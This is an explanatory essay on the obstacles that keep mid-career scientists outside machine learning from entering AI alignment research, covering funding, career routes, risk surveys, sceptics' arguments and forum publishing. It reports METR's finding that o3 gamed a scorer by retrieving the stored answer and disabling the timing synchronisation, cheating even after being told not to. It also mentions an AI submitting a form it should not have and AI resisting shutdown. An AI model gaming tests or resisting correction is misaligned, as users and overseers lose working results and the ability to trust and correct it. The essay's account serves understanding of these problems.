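# What keeps established researchers outside machine learning from working on AI alignment

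## What is alignment work, and who are the outsiders who consider it?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing serious harm from AI. Alignment concerns systems that pursue something other than what people intend. AI safety also covers misuse, such as someone using a model to plan a cyberattack, where the model does what its user wants.

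Many alignment researchers chose the subject because they think a capable enough system with the wrong aims would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that a system that aims at things people do not want might form and carry out plans that leave people with little influence over the world. Alignment also matters commercially, because customers do not want a product that does something other than what they asked for.

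People who work on alignment often say the field needs mathematicians, physicists, economists and psychologists, but few established researchers in those subjects seem to have moved into it. An established outsider is a mid-career or senior researcher whose training and record lie outside machine learning, the branch of computer science behind present-day AI. Examples include a tenured number theorist and an economist who has studied auctions for twenty years. The term doesn't cover a machine-learning professor who moves from image recognition to alignment, or a physics student choosing a first research topic. The distinguishing feature of established outsiders is a home field, the discipline in which they built their reputation and could happily go on working.

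### A program that met its objective

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contains a short example of what alignment researchers worry about. METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models, asked o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to write a fast version of a routine that runs on a graphics chip. An automatic scorer would first work out the correct answer, then run and time the routine and compare its output with that answer.

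The program that o3 wrote skips the calculation. It searches the running scorer for the stored correct answer and returns that. It also switches off the step that makes the clock wait for the graphics chip to finish, so the measured time falls almost to zero. The program did extremely well on the stated objective, a correct output in the shortest time, but METR still had no fast routine. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. Training rewards a model for a score that only stands in for what the designers want, and the model finds a way to get the score without doing what they want.

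METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, which suggests that it had not misread the request. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted. In a separate task, METR added instructions to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. Cheating was rare overall, at 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but on one task in another set o3 eventually cheated in every run.

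METR considered the actual harm slight because the cheating was easy to spot. Cheating is a harder problem in work that people cannot check. If developers penalise only the cheating they detect, they may train a model to cheat in ways they do not detect, and finding no cheating would then be weak evidence that the model does not cheat.

The behaviour has persisted in later models. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain the answer to hard problems instead of deriving it. The behaviour also affects more than test scores. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged their real-world impact minimal.

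Most alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers test models for behaviour like o3's, study their internal workings to explain why they act as they do (interpretability), or design safeguards that would work even if a model had bad aims. A smaller group does theory, such as proving theorems about the properties a safe learning algorithm should have, or about ways to check whether a system has them. The field has no agreed method, and 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that somebody in it will probably think their chosen approach is useless. This may attract or alarm a chemist or an economist, whose discipline settled its basic methods long ago.

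### How the field grew

Alignment research began outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the modern field to his work. He wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design, and also wrote a very long Harry Potter fan fiction. Many prominent researchers say that one or the other led them to join the field.

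Academics entered the field slowly. In a 2003 paper, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularised the "paperclip maximiser", a powerful machine that pursues its only goal, making paperclips, by converting everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Even so, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

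From the early 2010s DeepMind, and later OpenAI, gave researchers time, money and computing power for alignment that universities could not match. These companies, together with Anthropic and a few others, are now the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. Around 2022, as they turned to commercial products, they tightened control over what their staff could publish. Researchers who wanted fewer corporate constraints could go to non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR. In 2023 the British and American governments each set up an institute, now named the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation respectively. Some people have worked at several of these organizations. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off, and then became head of safety at the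 American institute.

Two communities grew up alongside the organisations. The rationalist community formed around Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning and around LessWrong, a website where members discuss those writings and other topics. Alignment researchers often post their results on LessWrong, partly because it is faster than publishing in a journal. The Alignment Forum is a linked site with restricted membership. A job in the field is not enough to join, and people must earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good alignment work on LessWrong.

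Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Its early causes included malaria nets and deworming programmes, and existential risk from AI is now one of its main concerns. The two communities overlap. A researcher can work on alignment without joining either, but their habits have shaped the field, and some academics find those habits off-putting.

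### Who does the work and who pays for it

Alignment researchers work at frontier labs, universities, non-profits and government institutes. The labs pay their own teams. Outside them, Transformer reports, American federal agencies have shown a limited appetite for alignment research, so most organisations turn to private donors, very often donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It had by about then put more than $205 million since January 2024 into non-profits, universities and individual researchers working on advanced AI. (It is also the main funder of Transformer.)

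Nobody knows precisely how large the field is. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives roughly 1,100 to a few thousand people working on existential risks from AI. This is the best recent figure, but it is loose. It includes policy and other non-technical work, so alignment researchers are only part of the total, and comparing it with the 300 would exaggerate the growth. Such counts also tend to start from lists of organisations known for AI safety, and they miss professors who do relevant work under another name. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single conservation charity, employs between 3,000 and 4,000 people.

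Most of the growth has been among young people. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the programme's admission rate is now close to Harvard's. None of these figures measures how many people came from another discipline in mid-career.

### Four routes in

An established outsider who wants to work on alignment can do it in four ways, and they ask for very different sacrifices.

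The least disruptive option is to take on a project while staying in one's present post. The researcher keeps their salary, students and standing in their home field, but has fewer hours for research in that field. Such a project usually lacks access to the labs' unreleased models and large computing clusters. Theoretical work needs neither, and an experimenter can use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and study. The work need not be labelled as safety research, and 80,000 Hours points out that a lot of relevant university research isn't.

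Temporary leave, such as a sabbatical, lets researchers work full-time on alignment while their university holds their post open. It also leaves a gap in their output in their home field and often requires some months in another city. Programmes for people at this stage are new. In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months, with up to 30 places a year, and one of its three tracks is partly for established academics considering a sabbatical. Residents spend at least a third of their time in a MATS office in London, Berkeley or Washington, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an online directory.

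That autumn Anthropic advertised paid placements of six weeks, three months or six months for professors in quantitative disciplines, technical founders and senior engineers. It did not require a background in machine learning, arguing that senior people in quantitative fields are often already excellent at framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing. But it wanted people who intended to move into the field full time, so a professor who planned to return to teaching after the placement would not quite fit.

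Being able to return to their old job matters a great deal to established researchers. *A proposed strategy* calls it "a bit unreasonable" to ask somebody established to quit a job and take a large pay cut for a three-month fellowship with no stable job at the end. Most fellowships offer these terms because their organisers designed them for beginners. A sabbatical removes much of the objection, but it still applies fully to scientists on fixed-term contracts or at institutes that grant no leave.

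Researchers who take a job at a non-profit or government institute give up their current post and the tenure that comes with it. At a non-profit they can keep much of an academic's independence, since groups such as Redwood and Apollo try to offer the kind of freedom a university would. Both options are less secure, because non-profits depend on their donors and government institutes depend on the government of the day.

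A researcher who joins an AI company also leaves their post, and gives up the final say over what to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers during review, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. In exchange, the researcher gets high pay and the best chance of working directly on the most capable models, though access varies within companies and some employees report having little more than academics do. The researcher keeps their skills and judgement, and perhaps some ties to their home field if the company lets them publish.

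Some company jobs for outside scholars are not alignment jobs. In *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, Anthropic advertises four months of paid work for philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, and experts in policy and law. Most of the listed duties are testing and improving Claude's reasoning in the fellow's own discipline. Some of that work may bear on alignment, but a philosopher who expected to study how to keep AI systems under control might find the job different from what they expected.

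An obstacle on one route into alignment work may not exist on another. A university's rules on outside grants may prevent a project by a current employee, but they don't affect someone who has resigned. A partner's career can rule out a move to San Francisco without affecting work that a mathematician does at home. "Why don't more senior scientists work on alignment?" therefore has no single answer, and a reply that resolves an obstacle for a company recruit may not resolve it for a professor who wants to stay put.

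Most of the evidence on these obstacles describes people other than established researchers outside machine learning, so it may not fully apply to them. *A proposed strategy* is about mid-career professionals, but it gives priority to roles in communications, operations and management. The MATS application figures describe people near the start of their careers, and the researchers whom Transformer interviewed mostly work in AI already. A student who tries alignment for a summer risks far less than a professor who runs a laboratory, and a machine-learning researcher doesn't have to learn the field from scratch.

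## Do scientists outside machine learning think the danger is real?

A physicist or economist who thinks AI poses little danger has a reason to stay in their own subject. It is hard to say how many hold that view, because the best-known surveys on AI risk went to people who work on AI, and when Nature polled 1,907 scientists in June 2026, it asked about AI tools rather than catastrophe. The evidence on established researchers outside the field consists mainly of open letters, essays and answers from the audience of a public lecture, so the opinions of AI researchers have to serve as a starting point.

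### What AI researchers tell surveys

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people who had published AI papers (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They invited almost 100,000 people and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, ahead of other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%).

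We can't infer from the 3.4% how many researchers think extinction is possible, because the question asked only for their greatest worry, and those who named something else may still think it possible. The team also sorted the answers into about 50 categories, so even the most common one contained barely a tenth of them. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam explains that she did the sorting mostly by hand and that it involved subjective judgement. She adds that the 3% figure is incomplete, since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Some answers fell into several categories, so the two groups together make up at most 7.4%.

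Asking for a probability gives a different picture. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using several versions of a question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results for the version that asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures.

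O'Donovan and colleagues object to this method, arguing that asking for a forecast treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) makes a related complaint about "p(doom)", the AI industry's name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Shendruk says the number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. That is true, since there are no past cases from which to estimate how often AI causes extinction. A figure of 5% is better read as a sign of how seriously someone takes the possibility.

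Both formats misrepresent opinion. Asking for a probability produces a number even from people who may never have thought about the question, while an open question about the greatest worry misses people who take extinction seriously but worry more about something else. The same researcher could name misinformation in the UCL survey and put the chance of extinction at 5% in the other.

Agreement with a statement about AI risk is also easy to misread, because someone can think a risk deserves researchers' attention and still think it gets too much in the press. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers, with some engineers and a few AI safety researchers. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone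 answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

Field also tested whether respondents knew some basic ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. People who knew the idea better were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity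 with the research, but people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

AI researchers may have become more worried since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But people can want a slower pace because of lost jobs or security breaches, without expecting extinction. Answers about pace also seem to depend on wording. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, each with a different question. The share of American adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%.

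These findings can't be applied directly to established researchers outside machine learning. The UCL sample includes scientists from other disciplines who use AI in their research, and about a quarter of respondents said their job involved AI only "somewhat" or less. But the team compared answers by gender, type of employer and attitudes, not by discipline. The team also cites sociological work predicting that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step away. If that holds for AI, a chemist may be more certain than a machine-learning researcher that the danger is real, or that it isn't.

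### The sceptics' arguments

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers about their views on AI risk. Field took the most common objections from 42 of those interviews, in which Gates had presented the standard arguments for existential risk, and asked the survey's respondents whether they agreed with them. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Another 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

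Hawthorne, a philosopher, breaks the case for human extinction from AI into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A scientist new to the subject may want to know how software could do that, so the second premise needs a mechanism. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the one favoured by MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. They expect AI that far surpasses people to pursue goals, and to have the wrong ones if developers use anything like present methods.

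Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why an AI with the wrong goals would be lethal. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a system that always does whatever maximises some quantity. Such a system has a reason to control anything that helps it influence that quantity, which may be almost everything. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy both, but the two may still fight if they need the same machinery and energy to make them. Humanity would need that energy too, for food and heating, so the system could come into conflict with people without hating them. It would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it could not maximise anything afterwards. This is the usual answer to the 35% who would simply turn it off.

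The argument is weaker for systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly. Most people want things without trying to seize every resource on Earth, and an AI might be the same. The argument also leaves out what the system would physically do. One reply is that an amateur playing a top Go program should expect to lose, even without knowing which move will beat them. Bensinger and colleagues point out that Go programs went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best in about a year. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times. It could not practise taking over a country that way. The sceptics are wrong that nobody has proposed a mechanism, but the proposed one depends on how future systems will pursue goals, which nobody knows yet.

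Some sceptics think the danger is a marketing story. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the idea that AI could destroy humanity. This suspicion is reasonable, because a company that warns about the power of its product is also advertising it. In the UCL survey, 10% of researchers who did not think AGI inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did.

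However, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about this fear years before the first frontier lab opened, and some people who share it have no stake in the industry. In September 2026, forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, about existential risk from AI. Green (2026) argues in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see for themselves that the speed of AI development is very worrying. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry.

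*Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted Nurse to declare an AI "emergency". Their letter is good evidence that the worry is more than company hype. It is weaker evidence that extinction is likely, because mathematicians who watch AI improve at mathematics learn how capable it is becoming, but not much about what it would do with more power. The 42 signatures also don't show what the Society's other Fellows think.

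Other critics object that talk of extinction distracts from harm that people are already doing with AI. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue from the history of technology that its greatest risks come from the people who control it. They were responding to a 2023 statement, signed by many prominent AI researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

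The usual reply is that the same research can help with both. Cheating on coding tasks, as o3 did in METR's tests, is a nuisance to users now and would be dangerous in a much more capable system. This reply doesn't fully answer Lazar and colleagues' argument. If the problem is who controls AI, alignment could make it worse, because an aligned system does what its owner intends, even when that is something terrible. An economist or political scientist who finds their argument convincing may have good reason to study competition between AI companies, or limits on government power, instead of alignment.

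Other sceptics accept that AI will become powerful but expect it to change the world slowly. Hospitals, companies and governments take years to adopt new technology, which gives people time to notice faults and fix them. O'Donovan and colleagues think many AI researchers are close to this view and see AI as a "normal" technology. The best reply is that the most dangerous uses may not depend on wide adoption. An AI company can use a new model in its own research straight away, and Bensinger and colleagues expect human-level systems to lead quickly to far more capable ones. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast AI can improve inside a few companies. Slow adoption also helps only with faults that people can detect.

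Experimental scientists may object to the quality of the evidence. Critics have compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI model seems to pursue a hidden aim, with research on ape language in the 1970s. Researchers reported that chimpanzees could combine signs into something like sentences, but later analysis suggested that the animals were often copying their trainers or responding to their trainers' prompts. Similarly, a model that lies in an artificial test may only be continuing a story that the experimenters began.

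The best reply is to run better experiments, as some researchers do. METR, for example, tested how often o3 cheated and assumed nothing about what the model wanted. If many other studies don't meet this standard, the field could use people who know how to design controls, such as experimental psychologists. Poor experiments are a reason to doubt their particular findings, but they aren't evidence that the danger is small.

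### How one mathematician weighed the question

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an unusually frank account of trying to make up his mind about the danger. Gowers won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 1998. Until recently he worried much more about climate change than about AI.

In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. He mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he doubted that it had any. Gowers now regards most of what he said then as "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind when someone first thinks about a subject. The second layer consists of the standard rejoinders, the third of replies to those rejoinders, and so on. He compares people who stop at the first layer to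 climate-change deniers who repeat a claim whose rebuttal they could find with a quick search.

One reply to his argument about wants is that behaviour matters more than inner experience. When o3 searched the scorer for the stored answer, it acted as something that wanted a high score would act, whether or not it wanted anything. A sceptic can answer that cheating on a single task is very different from pursuing a goal for months against human opposition. This objection is better than the original because researchers can test how long a model pursues a goal and how much opposition it takes to stop it.

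Gowers returned to the question when Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow mathematician who had decided to move into AI safety, was setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked him to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed, although he was not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman. He did not know how worried he should be, and the stakes were high enough that he wanted many people to think seriously about the danger. He then began reading about the subject, and finished Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within a day, finding it better than he had expected.

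Gowers had avoided reading about the danger partly because he was afraid that it might convince him. If he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would feel obliged to make a big effort to reduce the risk. He had put off Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, having heard that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. A survey in 2024 would probably have counted him as unconcerned and missed this reason. Nobody knows how common such avoidance is, but it seems especially likely in people with settled careers, who have more to give up if the argument is right.

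Gowers also calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million, so even a small contribution might be worthwhile. This is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, since 0.001 times a world population of about 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. If it instead means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 10%, the figure would be 820,000. Either number would justify a great deal of work, but both depend on mathematicians being able to reduce the risk at all. With stakes this large, the same calculation could be used to justify almost any project that someone thought had a small chance of success.

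Gowers joined the panel although he remains too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk. His is a single, unusual case, since he had a friend in the field and had already spent three hours arguing with its best-known pessimist.

### Can an argument change people's minds?

Before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked people to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. At the event, Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

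Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares use the middle of each range to report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Those who knew least beforehand changed their answers most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine chose a higher range afterwards and none chose a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none chose a higher range and two chose a lower one.

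The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement. Eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, and another 23 worked in scientific fields outside academia. The study had no comparison group, its second survey took place the same evening, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just listened to him for an hour.

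Field ran a more controlled test on AI researchers. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, but only 87 people reached that part of the survey, so it could easily have missed a small effect. An hour of discussion may persuade more people than a page of text, or the Harvard audience may have been easier to persuade because they chose to come. A sceptical economist probably knows as little about the arguments as the Harvard newcomers did, but might never have gone to the talk.

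### Is belief in extinction necessary?

Scientists can find alignment worth studying without expecting extinction. Anyone who pays for working software has reason to care about a model that cheats on a test and hides it. In the UCL survey of AI researchers, 4.0% named errors and other limits on performance as their main concern, slightly more than named existential risk. A further 3.8% named the difficulty of understanding how models reach their answers, which interpretability research tries to reduce.

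Even prominent sceptics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguish AI safety from AI doom (Pinker, 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). Public argument can blur that distinction and turn personal. Pinker had earlier given reasons why AI might not be so dangerous, and *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) called his public writing on the subject "dishonorable". A scientist who follows such exchanges could easily conclude that alignment is only for people who expect AI doom.

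Ordinary concerns justify some kinds of alignment work better than others, though. The most common worry in the UCL survey was malicious use, which alignment does little to prevent. Companies have a commercial reason to fix failures that customers notice, so a professor who cares only about reliability may sensibly leave those to them. Companies are more likely to neglect failures that nobody can see, or problems with systems more capable than the people checking them. Those problems look more urgent to someone who expects such systems soon.

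Belief in the danger matters most when the work requires a large sacrifice. A statistician who finds extinction far-fetched might happily spend a few months, while keeping their current job, on better ways to detect when coding models cheat. They would probably need to think the danger serious and fairly close before giving up tenure for a job at a non-profit.

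## Why is so much of the literature on forums, and how hard is it to read?

A statistician who is new to alignment will want to read forum posts as well as journals and textbooks, because researchers have published much of the field's theory on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

### How the forums publish research

Anyone with an account can post on LessWrong. Readers vote posts up or down, which affects how prominently the site displays them. Votes from users with a longer record of popular posts count for more. Criticism appears in the comments, often within hours, and authors can answer it there.

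The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 and shares LessWrong's software and database. Its members can post without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Non-members can submit a post for review, which may take a few days. In 2021 the Forum had only about 50 to 100 members, according to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the site's guide for newcomers.

A job in alignment isn't enough to join the Alignment Forum, mainly because members can promote posts and the site's team treats them as curators. In a reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, one of the team explained that they almost never invite anyone without a long record of good alignment work. A distinguished physicist who is new to alignment would therefore start on the same terms as a student. But anyone can read the Forum and discuss its posts on LessWrong, so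 the rule affects an outsider's standing more than their access.

### Why researchers post instead of writing papers

One attraction of forums is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to spend on writing.

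Others post on forums because they prefer the discussion there. In a 2023 LessWrong post, *Publish or perish*, the Montreal professor David Krueger urged alignment researchers to write proper papers. A commenter who had just moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong disagreed, arguing that experts discuss journal articles in private but discuss posts in public, where everyone can learn from the objections.

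Alignment researchers also had trouble finding reviewers who knew the subject. As late as 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* reported no known technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed publication, think suitable reviewers are still hard to find. In their view, traditional journals often lack knowledge of the alignment literature, and machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in what models can do. The founders have an interest in criticizing existing venues, but a theorist with no benchmark results would probably agree with them.

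Krueger asked people outside universities and the big AI companies why they didn't write papers for machine-learning conferences. They said they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy and didn't want to. The first reason matters most to established researchers outside machine learning, because people who write only for close colleagues have little need to explain their terms.

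Krueger also suggested, "cynically", that not publishing creates a moat, because newcomers have to talk to the people who already work on a topic, and those people avoid competition from anyone more skilled. Commenters replied that anyone can read a forum post for free, while many journals charge for access. But a free post can still keep people out if they need weeks of background reading to follow it. One commenter's simpler explanation was that preparing papers is boring, so people exaggerate the downsides of doing it.

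Krueger called his account a "stylized" version of a few conversations, so it doesn't show how common each reason was.

### How much is on the forums?

The best count, though old, comes from *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022). It collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 papers from arXiv, the free server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share papers before peer review. Theory appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. The three-to-one ratio exaggerates the forum's share of the work, since a post can be a few paragraphs long and a paper may take months. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research.

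Conferences now publish far more safety research, but not on every topic. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 97.1% appeared at machine-learning or language-processing venues and the rest at three ethics venues. The count left out forums, so it can't be used to update the 2022 ratio. Only 28 of the papers, or 1.3%, were about control (safeguards meant to work even against a model with bad aims), scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Someone who read only these conference papers would barely encounter the possibility that a model might hide its aims.

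Nobody seems to have measured how often papers cite forum posts, or how often forum posts cite papers. Some papers do cite forum posts, such as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which lists an Alignment Forum post among its references.

### Four terms in one sentence

Newcomers have to deal with sentences like this invented one: "Even if we avoid Goodharting the reward, we may get a mesa-optimiser that isn't inner aligned, so we should aim for corrigibility."

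To Goodhart a measure is to pursue it so hard that it stops tracking what it was meant to represent. The term comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments use them for control. For example, the AI model o3 improved a program's measured time without improving the program, by stopping the clock from waiting for the graphics chip.

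Medical researchers know the problem from surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats predicted death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of the drugs suppressed the beats, but more patients died on them than on a placebo.

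Goodharting has a close equivalent in economics, the theory of multitask incentives. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people for the easily measured part of a job can draw their effort away from the rest, so a weaker incentive may work better. An economist may already know more about Goodharting than many people who use the word.

"Mesa-optimiser" is harder to translate. Developers train a model with an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise its score. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that runs its own search, comparing possible actions by how well they serve some goal. The nearest established idea comes from biology. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet it produced people, who make their own plans and use contraception. But an AI developer can't use biology to predict when training will produce such a system, or what goal it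 will have. It is also unclear how much today's models work this way, although there is some evidence that AI systems can learn internal processes resembling optimisation.

A model is inner aligned if the goal it pursues matches the one that training rewarded. Suppose designers reward a model for reaching the exit of a maze, and in every training maze the exit has a green door. The model might learn to look for green doors. Its scores would be perfect until it met a maze with a green door somewhere else. (Outer alignment asks a separate question, whether the reward captures what people want in the first place. In o3's test it did not.)

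An economist may recognise the principal-agent problem, in which one person relies on another whose interests differ from theirs and whose actions they can't fully observe. The comparison helps, but in standard models the agent's preferences are given, and the problem is to design a contract that makes the agent behave well. Training creates something like preferences, and they can come out wrong even when the reward, which corresponds to the contract, is exactly right. Statisticians may find it easier to think of two hypotheses that fit the same data equally well.

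A corrigible system lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off, even when its goal gives it a reason to resist. The closest comparison is again an agent, in this case an employee who accepts dismissal. An economist might suggest the equivalent of severance pay, so that the system expects as much reward for being switched off as for carrying on. It would then have no reason to resist, but also no reason to keep the switch working. If it expected even slightly more reward for being switched off, it would have a reason to make that happen.

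Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the problem using game theory. In their model, a system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because it can learn about what they want from their decision. An economist could follow this model without any forum vocabulary. The employment comparison still doesn't fully cover corrigibility, because employers can rely on courts, and nobody has an equivalent for a system more capable than its overseers.

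In plain English, the invented sentence means "Even if the reward remains a good measure of what we want, training may produce a system that pursues a different goal, so we should build systems that people can still correct." The idea isn't especially difficult, but the reader needed four definitions to understand about twenty words. Comparing Goodharting to a familiar concept saves time. Such comparisons are a good start for the other three terms, but an expert who stops there may solve the wrong problem.

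### Other obstacles for readers

Many posts also assume that the reader knows earlier ones. The Alignment Forum's guide recommends four "sequences", each a series of posts on one approach. One commenter who followed this advice in late 2021 began with the first, *Embedded Agency*, found it a confusing introduction, and did not realise there was anything else important to read. Another commenter later complained that the list contained nothing on interpretability, by then a large part of the field.

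Machine-learning researchers also struggle to read forum posts. One commented on *Publish or perish* that research on LessWrong was often even harder to understand than academic papers, and had heard the same from colleagues who didn't know the safety literature well. Another commenter had shown posts to people in machine learning, some of whom didn't understand them well enough to call them wrong. These are only anecdotes, but a chemist would presumably find the posts no easier.

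Citing a post is awkward because its author can change it at any time. After commenters objected to Krueger's remark about a moat, he added "or indirect" to a footnote about people's subconscious incentives. One commenter then argued that the earlier version had made a stronger accusation.

*Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* asks for a ready-made reference for each page, a feature that MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, already had. Commenters thought this would be easy to add, but disagreed about how hard it would be to get posts into Google Scholar, which many academics use to find work and count citations. Researchers also have to decide what kind of source a post is. When a dissertation writer asked for help in *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, one reply advised judging each post separately, since some resemble unreviewed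 papers and others news reports.

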